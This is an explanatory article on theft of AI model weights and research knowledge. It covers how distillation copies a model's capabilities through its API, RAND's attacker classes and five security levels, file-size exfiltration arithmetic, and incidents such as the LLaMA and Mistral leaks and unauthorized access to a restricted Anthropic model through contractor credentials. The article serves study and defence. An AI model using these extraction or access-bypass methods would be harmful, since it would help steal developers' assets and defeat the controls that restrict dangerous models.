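# Theft of AI model weights and capabilities, and the competition that drives it

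## What can be copied from an AI developer, and how

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, one fragment at a time. To train a model, developers run enormous quantities of text through it and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. They then train it further to follow instructions, write software and refuse dangerous requests. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

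Training at that level is expensive, but there are two ways to get the benefit without the expense. An intruder or a disloyal employee can take the file that holds the weights. Or a competitor can get access to the model as a customer would, send it millions of questions, and train its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, which began as a routine technique and still is one inside most AI companies. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that rivals use it to copy American models. By 2026 Congress and US intelligence agencies had taken up the complaint, though whether to call it theft is still disputed.

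### Weights, research knowledge and behaviour

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators what an AI developer has to lose: its models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Hardware matters least here because a stolen chip design is of limited use to anyone without a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of those.

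The weights are the most valuable item. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, which makes them awkward but possible to smuggle out. Anyone who obtains the file has the model and all its capabilities, without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. They can also alter the model, such as by training away its safeguards, or build on it. Developers therefore guard weights more closely than anything else they own, and RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for protecting them.

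Research knowledge, which Toner calls algorithmic secrets, is harder to define. It covers the design of a model, the recipe (the order of steps in its training), practical know-how, and ideas that nobody has yet tried. Some of it is in code, but one sentence in an internal chat channel can be enough to reveal a secret, and researchers take a good deal of it with them when they change employers. Someone who obtains a recipe still has to find chips, assemble data and pay for a training run to produce a model. But a recipe also helps with later models, whereas a stolen weights file contains only one model, as it was on the day of the theft.

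The third asset is the model's behaviour. Developers sell access to it through an API, an interface that accepts a request from a program and returns an answer. One request and its response count as an exchange. In distillation, a copyist collects exchanges and uses them as training data, without ever touching the weights. The data is useful only to somebody who already has a model to train and the computing power to train it. Toner was firm that distillation cannot take a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work, but she could not say from public information how large the saving has been for Chinese companies.

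### Distillation as its inventors described it

The central idea of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) was that a model's behaviour can carry its knowledge to another model without the weights. The Google researchers thought people tended to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which made it hard to see how the network could change form and keep that knowledge. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A smaller network with quite different weights can learn the same mapping if it has enough examples.

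The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions engineers averaged, and these were too slow and costly to serve to many users. The researchers therefore trained the large system first (now called the teacher) and then trained a small one (the student) to reproduce its probabilities.

The teacher's probabilities matter because they contain more information than the right answer alone. An image-recognition network shown a picture of a BMW may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one it assigns to "carrot". The plain label "BMW" doesn't include this information. Hinton and colleagues called such full lists of probabilities soft targets.

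One obstacle is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer and leaves the rest too close to zero to influence training. The 2015 method therefore softens the list. For each possible answer *i* the network computes a raw score $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the answers.

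Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and only three words can follow. The teacher's raw scores are 4 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 0 for "shoe". The table gives the teacher's probabilities at two temperatures and two imaginary students' probabilities at temperature 2.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student A, T = 2 | Student B, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
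| mug | 0.117 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| shoe | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Both students give "cup" the same probability, so a comparison on the right answer alone, at this temperature, would rate them equal. Student A, though, treats a shoe as being as likely as a mug. The usual measure of the gap between a teacher's probabilities *p* and a student's probabilities *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

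$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For student A this comes to 0.67 ln(0.67/0.60) + 0.24 ln(0.24/0.20) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.20), or about 0.046. For student B it is about 0.013. A perfect match would score zero. (Hinton and colleagues wrote their objective as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, which differs from the divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher. The teacher does not change during the exercise, so lowering one lowers the other.)

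Training then nudges the student's raw scores to shrink the gap. The slope of the objective for each score is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, which for student A is −0.035 for "cup", −0.02 for "mug" and +0.055 for "shoe". A training step moves each score against its slope, so "cup" and "mug" go up and "shoe" comes down, with "shoe" moving the most. After many such steps over many examples, the engineers set the student's temperature back to 1 for use. Where they also know the correct answers, they can add an ordinary objective for matching them, usually with a much lower weight. They then multiply the soft-target part by $T^2$, because its slopes shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises.

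This simple procedure worked well in early experiments. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the normal way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In a speech-recognition experiment, a single distilled model kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

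In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the material they used for distillation. The student never saw a 3, but it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its built-in tendency to answer "3". It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for other digits, which reflected, for example, how far a particular 2 or 8 resembled a 3. A student can evidently learn more from a teacher than the subject matter of the examples would suggest.

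### When only text comes back

An engineer who distils an in-house model can read off every probability. An outsider usually cannot. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation*, draws this contrast: a company working on its own models may train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities and activations, while the copyist often has the outputs and nothing else. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which say that others have copied them.)

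In the tea example, the outsider sends the unfinished sentence and receives the word "cup". The 0.117 for "mug" stays on the developer's servers. All the student can do is treat the teacher's text as correct and learn to make it more probable. For a request *x* and an answer consisting of the words $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The student is given the request and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to the word the teacher produced next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. If the word is "cup" and the student gave it 0.60 at ordinary temperature, the penalty is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. The correction is cruder than before. The probability of "cup" rises, and if "mug" and "shoe" started with equal probabilities, theirs fall by equal amounts, because the single word "cup" doesn't show which of them is the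 better alternative.

Collecting many answers makes up for part of this. If the copyist asks the same question a hundred times and the teacher samples its words at ordinary temperature, about 87 answers will read "cup", 12 "mug" and one or two "shoe", and the average penalty over those answers approaches the cross-entropy of the 2015 method. In practice, nobody needs to repeat one question so often, because a long answer contains hundreds of word choices, each drawn from the teacher's probabilities, and a large collection of answers samples those probabilities widely. This is one reason copyists want so many exchanges.

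The procedure is short. For *DistillGuard*, a test of defences against copying, Jiang (2026) wrote 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming, the rest open-ended), collected one answer to each from the teacher, and fine-tuned the student on the pairs. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The teacher had 14 billion weights and the student 7 billion, and both came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Jiang assumed the simplest possible copyist, who asks each question once and filters nothing.

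### The uses of a teacher's answers

Pairs of requests and answers for supervised fine-tuning, as in Jiang's procedure, are the simplest thing to copy from a teacher model. Toner thinks "distillation" now commonly means generating training data automatically in this way, at a time when good data is scarce and strongly affects how capable a model becomes.

A model's answers are more useful to a copier when they include the working. Many current models write out a reasoning trace, a step-by-step attempt at the problem, before they give an answer. Jiang tested the value of such working by removing it from the teacher's responses and leaving only the final results. The student trained on full responses solved 67.8 per cent of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 31.4 per cent for the student trained on bare results. Removing the working did no harm for programming, probably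 because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning that produced it. Both scores were measured after training, so the gap shows how much the working added to the data, not how much either student gained from its teacher. The result comes from two related models of modest size, but it fits with what developers do. They generally hide the full traces of their reasoning models from customers, and the Forum treats attempts to extract them as among the most urgent forms of copying.

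A teacher can also supply problems instead of solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks, each with a reliable way to tell success from failure. For example, a student can learn from a programming exercise that comes with automatic tests without ever seeing the teacher's solution. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the copying it detected had two goals, which were to collect high-quality responses to train on directly and to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks.

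A copyist can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, by sending it each answer with a rubric. If the teacher gives four answers to the same question 2, 4, 5 and 9 out of ten, a common form of the method compares each mark with the average, 5, and trains the student to make the answer that scored 9 more probable and those that scored 2 and 4 less probable. Because the teacher contributes only its judgement and the student wrote all the text, a later search of the student's output for the teacher's phrasing might find nothing. Anthropic says that some of the traffic it blocked used Claude in this way, as a reward model, the component that scores answers in reinforcement learning. The Forum describes two variations, in which the copyist asks the teacher to explain how it arrived at a mark, which exposes its criteria, or to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning that the copyist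 supplies. It also lists a technique in which a separate model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until that model can no longer distinguish them.

### Ordinary practice and illicit distillation

None of these techniques is improper in itself, and developers routinely apply them to their own models, because large models are slow and expensive to run and most requests do not need them. Toner notes that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to sell a faster and cheaper option, and the Forum mentions models small enough to run on a customer's own device. In these cases, the company owns both the original model and the one derived from it. Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, have licences that permit these techniques. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and according to Toner most people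 in the field regard that as legitimate so long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

Whether distillation is illicit therefore depends on the circumstances. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities" and reproduce them in another model without authorisation. It adds that such campaigns typically rely on fraud, using networks of fake accounts opened with stolen credit cards, login details and API keys. The US government uses similar wording. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accept that distillation is "legitimate and useful" in research. They object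 to "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale", carried out through unauthorised access and by routes that hide the user's identity. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, refers to "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation".

Lack of permission, deception and scale recur in these definitions. Lack of permission is the most fundamental, since a developer that distils its own model wrongs nobody, even at enormous scale. Deception mostly follows from it, because a company that the developer would refuse as a customer has to pose as someone else, often through a proxy service that resells access and hides where requests come from. Scale is the vaguest. Neither Anthropic's definition nor the agencies' summary sets a threshold, and the campaigns that Anthropic listed in February 2026 ranged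 from about 150,000 exchanges to more than 13 million. However, scale is often what reveals the copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, fully reasoned data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Jiang goes further and says that a provider cannot distinguish a single distillation query from a legitimate one.

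Other definitions leave scale out. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. By that definition, a few thousand exchanges would be enough.

### The terms of service

Those terms are the contract a customer accepts in order to use a model, and Jiang reports that providers now explicitly forbid distillation in them. Toner reports that in the 2026 cases, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the users had broken the terms because they meant to train models that would compete directly with the company's own. The purpose therefore matters more than the technique. The same ten thousand answers might be acceptable as material for a university study but breach the contract as training data for a rival product. The developer sees the requests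 but not the training run, so it has to infer the purpose. In these cases, the developer that wrote the terms also decided that users had broken them.

Developers may also restrict who can be a customer. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that gets access through a proxy service breaches Anthropic's terms even before it trains a model.

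A contract gives the developer grounds to close an account or sue the account holder, but in general it binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some proxy operators save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories. A laboratory that buys its training data this way may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Property law does not clearly protect the developer in such cases. The Institute for Law & AI points out that distillation cannot copy the parts of a model that copyright might cover, such as its code. Toner suggests only that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

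## RAND's study of what it takes to protect model weights

Contracts and trade-secret law come into play after somebody has copied the weights. To prevent theft, developers depend on security measures such as encryption, guards and background checks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, sets out what that security involves, and later work has borrowed its vocabulary. Five of the six worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to the company's own summary of the study, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, so he may gain if developers spend more on protection.

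### Who might try, and how

RAND (2024) drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at one. The rest came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats. The researchers also looked for real cases of each kind of attack. They kept an attack on their list if they found such a case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

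The final list has 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories are common in ordinary computer intrusions: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Four more are physical entry, compromised suppliers, ways into guarded networks such as eavesdropping, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting an agent among job applicants. The last category is specific to AI and includes distillation. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

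RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to what a single operation has at its disposal.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget in US dollars, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | 1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker after easy targets | 1 | Weeks | 10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | 1 million |
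| OC4 | State agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | 10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | 1 billion |

RAND placed insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate. They fit the category awkwardly, since a disgruntled researcher does not have a million dollars or ten accomplices but already has access to sensitive systems. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, the top of the scale.

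For every kind of attack, the experts estimated how likely one operation from each class would be to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. A few of the RAND scores show the range:

| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
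| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of a site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts made these estimates for an imagined average technology company with only basic protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker a step nearer to the weights. The estimates therefore don't give the chance that somebody will steal a particular company's model. They also cover only single attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time, which matters when a state can carry out a hundred operations a year.

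Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for the three lower classes and higher for states (the study's text counts eight). A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore these nine. But the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, and RAND gave several reasons to suspect the scores were too low. National security officials told the researchers that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that has already built its tools can also reuse them for far less than they cost to develop.

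The experts gave distillation low scores for progress towards the weights or a close imitation of them. A company that only wants good training data has an easier task, so the scores may be compatible with the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. Most of the experts also said that they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI, and RAND marked distillation as something that could change quickly.

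### Five levels of protection

Each security level (SL) is designed to counter the attacker class with the same number, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND intended the levels as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard that a company could formally pass or fail.

SL1 should stop an amateur. The developer encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login and installs most software updates within two weeks. Much of this comes from using a large cloud provider and commercial security products. RAND advises against home-made substitutes at this stage because they tend to introduce new flaws. The security team may be one person.

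At SL2, the developer should be able to fend off most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. This mainly requires applying the industry's best practices everywhere. Weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to access the weights, outside specialists test the defences by attacking them, and qualified people are on call day and night. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

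SL3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the developer must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. Even authorised researchers can use the weights only through software that limits what they can copy, such as an interface that accepts and returns text. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make a full copy, and only with approval from several others, including a senior executive. To guard against distillation, the developer also monitors for abnormal numbers or patterns of queries and blocks them. It adds up queries across accounts in case a copyist has spread them over many false identities.

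SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. At this level, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate store, and simple special-purpose devices handle its few connections to the outside. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip using them. Nobody may bring a phone near the store. The developer vets its investors and has a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state hacking. The team can veto product decisions.

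SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities (OC5). RAND was more cautious about this level, writing that a system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The weights are kept either on a network with no outside connection or inside a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. Hardware and software come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier, and the system is protected at a level equivalent to that for Top Secret material in the United States.

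The top three levels also require two, four and eight independent layers of security. A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of knowing a way through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Real layers are rarely this independent, since one corrupt administrator or flawed component may defeat several at once, but the calculation explains why RAND doubled the number of layers as the attackers became more capable.

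The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper benchmarks are therefore a compromise between incompatible views.

### Why the size of the file helps

Many of the measures from SL3 upwards rely on the fact that a weights file is very large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder who copies it over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, needs

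$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 22\ \text{hours}$$

A theft that takes 22 hours could be over before the security team notices. But the time depends on the connection speed, which the defender controls. One SL3 option in RAND's study is a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

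Such a cap is tolerable for some kinds of work because legitimate users need only answers, measurements and charts, which are small, while a thief needs all or most of the model file. RAND estimated that a researcher can read at most about 100 bits a second, and 400 kilobytes an hour is almost nine times that. The cap also works even if nobody recognises the theft. Monitoring can miss a patient intruder who disguises the traffic, but a limit built into the hardware, such as a cable that cannot carry more, slows disguised traffic just as much.

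A thief can reduce the amount of data to steal, though. A model often works acceptably with its weights rounded to four bits each, which halves the file in this example to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each word, and RAND thought that a quarter of the total might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. That leaves 125 gigabytes, which would still take about 36 years to steal at 400 kilobytes an hour. Since thieves may find other ways to shrink the file, RAND recommended setting limits as if it were at most a tenth of its real size.

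The limit on the number of accounts is as important as the limit on each, because an attacker can split the theft among several accounts. RAND suggested that approved researchers might each have an allowance of one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two and a half months for the reduced file of 125 gigabytes.

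SL4 extends the cap to every connection between the protected store and the outside world. RAND's example is a cap of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights that is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years and stealing the reduced one two and a half, by which time the model would probably be out of date. But 50 gigabytes a year is only about 1,600 bytes a second, enough text for roughly 130 people reading at the speed RAND assumed, so a company with millions of customers could not serve them from one such store. It could set up many stores, each with its own cap, but an intruder who got into several could take a different part of the file from each.

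This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful. Judging from the arithmetic, it seems that each side had a different use in mind, since a cap suits a research server with a few dozen users much better than a public service. RAND said that the 5 per cent figure needed more research.

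A cap on network traffic cannot slow some kinds of theft. Somebody may walk out with a storage drive, so the higher security levels ban personal devices and search for hidden ones. At SL5, RAND would allow data to leave an isolated network only on media that hold less than a hundredth of the weights, and only after several people have reviewed the data. A cap also does little against distillation, because the copyist wants the model's answers, which the developer sells.

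### From "currently not possible" to a draft standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Developers had to keep their models online for paying customers, and RAND did not believe that products then on the market could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Tamperproof devices might let developers keep models both online and secure, but none suited to AI existed. Confidential computing on AI chips was too new to rely on and did not protect against physical attack. Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, would take years, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security agencies.

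In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of how to reach SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier that includes engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it. This draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, because a company that starts on those when the danger is obvious will be too late.

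The draft mainly considers a developer that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. Because that model doesn't serve paying customers, it can run on a network with no external connections. Every system on the network that touches the weights sits in a "weight enclave", which occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer choose the rate and suggest ways to work within it, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the method fails if models ever become small compared with the output people need from them.

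Another open problem is that developers may want to train one model in several data centres at once, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, enclaves may not connect to each other by network, so any data above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out such training. They suggest a speculative alternative in which couriers would in effect carry each day's updates between sites.

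AI chips were not ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell, a leading AI chip, still depended on a separate processor for part of its memory protection, and commercial chips were not designed to resist physical attack. New security features take years to design, so developers would have to negotiate with chip makers early. A private company may also be unable to vet its employees well enough without a government's powers. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, although the draft requires developers to try.

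### Research knowledge is harder to guard

RAND's original study dealt only with weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extended the same framework to research knowledge. To give a sense of how much this knowledge is worth, the report notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, almost a threefold gain each year.

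File size does not help the defender here, because a page of notes is only about three kilobytes. The cap that would delay a terabyte for 285 years would let that page through in 27 seconds. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights start with confining them to a few servers, which is hardly possible with knowledge that researchers carry in their heads.

Twenty experts contributed to the new study, which lists 44 kinds of attack, most of them from the earlier list. The six additions include drawing people out in conversation, reading over their shoulders and getting information from former employees. The experts worried most about attacks like these that work through people. They judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because those attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

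The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have much of it. At the second of five new levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised members, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff may not work remotely on protected research, they face travel restrictions, and some may have to live on site.

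A company can aim for different security levels for its weights and its knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for knowledge, which might suit a developer that thinks its models are the more likely target. Protecting the knowledge still depends partly on protecting the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

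### Developers' commitments and the cost to research

Developers make many of their security promises in voluntary safety frameworks, which tie the precautions for a model to its capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks often state which attackers a model should be safe from, but when RAND reviewed them in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete plans for stopping those attackers. RAND offered its five security levels as a rough blueprint for such plans.

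Companies have also helped plan for SL5, the top level, without promising to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the draft. The Task Force aims to give developers the option of SL5, leaving them to decide whether and when to use it.

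Outsiders cannot easily tell how far developers have got in protecting their weights, partly because a company that described its defences in detail would be helping attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The Task Force still treated SL5, the top level, as a goal for 2028 or 2029, and the hardware it calls for was not on the market in March 2026. This suggests that developers are somewhere between basic good practice and SL5, a range wide enough to include both companies whose models an ordinary insider could steal and companies that could hold off most intelligence agencies.

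One reason for not going higher is that strict security slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and a company's culture. Some insisted that weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so using them breaks the rules from SL3 upwards unless researchers run them on an isolated or output-limited machine. Compartmentalizing information also slows research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. A company that accepts these delays when its rivals don't risks falling behind.

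RAND replied that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict. A well-designed service can let many researchers query or fine-tune a model without holding a copy of the weights. This is persuasive for routine work but less so for research on the weights themselves, for which RAND could offer only slower or more expensive arrangements. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach. It bans interactive programming inside the enclaves but lets AI systems run quick experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the closed network, without full human review of the code.

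By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong protection would be costly. They still disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. The Task Force's plan would let a developer put off most of that disruption until it has a model that clearly justifies it. But the developer would still have to pay for the buildings, staff vetting and negotiations with chip makers years in advance, before it knows whether it will need them.

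## Leaks, break-ins and departing employees, 2023 to 2026

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights required no hacking. In 2023, Meta gave a model to people outside the company, and someone passed the files on. The same thing happened to the French developer Mistral around the end of that year. The break-ins and court cases of the following years mostly concerned research knowledge, business records, or the use of a model without permission, rather than weights.

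### Weights shared by people who had them

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the files to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Another person then suggested, on Meta's software page for LLaMA, that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth. Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it continued to supply researchers.

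Within days of the leak, hobbyists had the smallest LLaMA model running on a laptop. That June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta complaining that it had given too little thought to misuse. But Meta lost no sales, since LLaMA was not for sale, and in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use. LLaMA was also not quite at the frontier, and OpenAI launched GPT-4, a much stronger model, less than two weeks after the leak.

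In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a leaked Mistral model, under the name "miqu", to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model, which was available only through an API. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and said that the copy was watermarked and its weights had been rounded. At four bits each, the model's 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch did not demand that the uploader remove the files, and joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

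Both leaks happened because the developer had handed out the weights. RAND's advice that at most 20 people should be able to make a full copy would have been impossible to follow for a model sent to researchers around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic sell answers from their leading models but do not give customers the weights, so their customers cannot leak them. A thief would have to go through the staff and systems of the developer or of the cloud companies that run the models.

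### Intrusions that stopped short of the weights

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it, who said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and, they believed, was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

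Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, afterwards wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, a reason he called a pretext. The company denied that his warnings led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. The value of the stolen discussions is unknown, but they contained the kind of research knowledge that Toner and RAND consider hard to protect.

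In April 2026, unauthorised outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous for general release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and about 40 other organisations, to help them secure their systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group worked out where the model was by combining that person's login details with information from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment and AI training start-up.

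Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for hacking, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the activity had reached beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's own.

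Nothing in this account suggests that the group had the weights. Its members could send requests and read the answers for as long as the login worked, but they could not remove the safeguards or keep the model after Anthropic cut them off. The incident is still awkward for Anthropic, because the restricted release was meant to control who used the model. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the group had needed only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a good guess. A group with such access could also have saved the answers as training data for distillation, although Bloomberg's source did not say that this one had.

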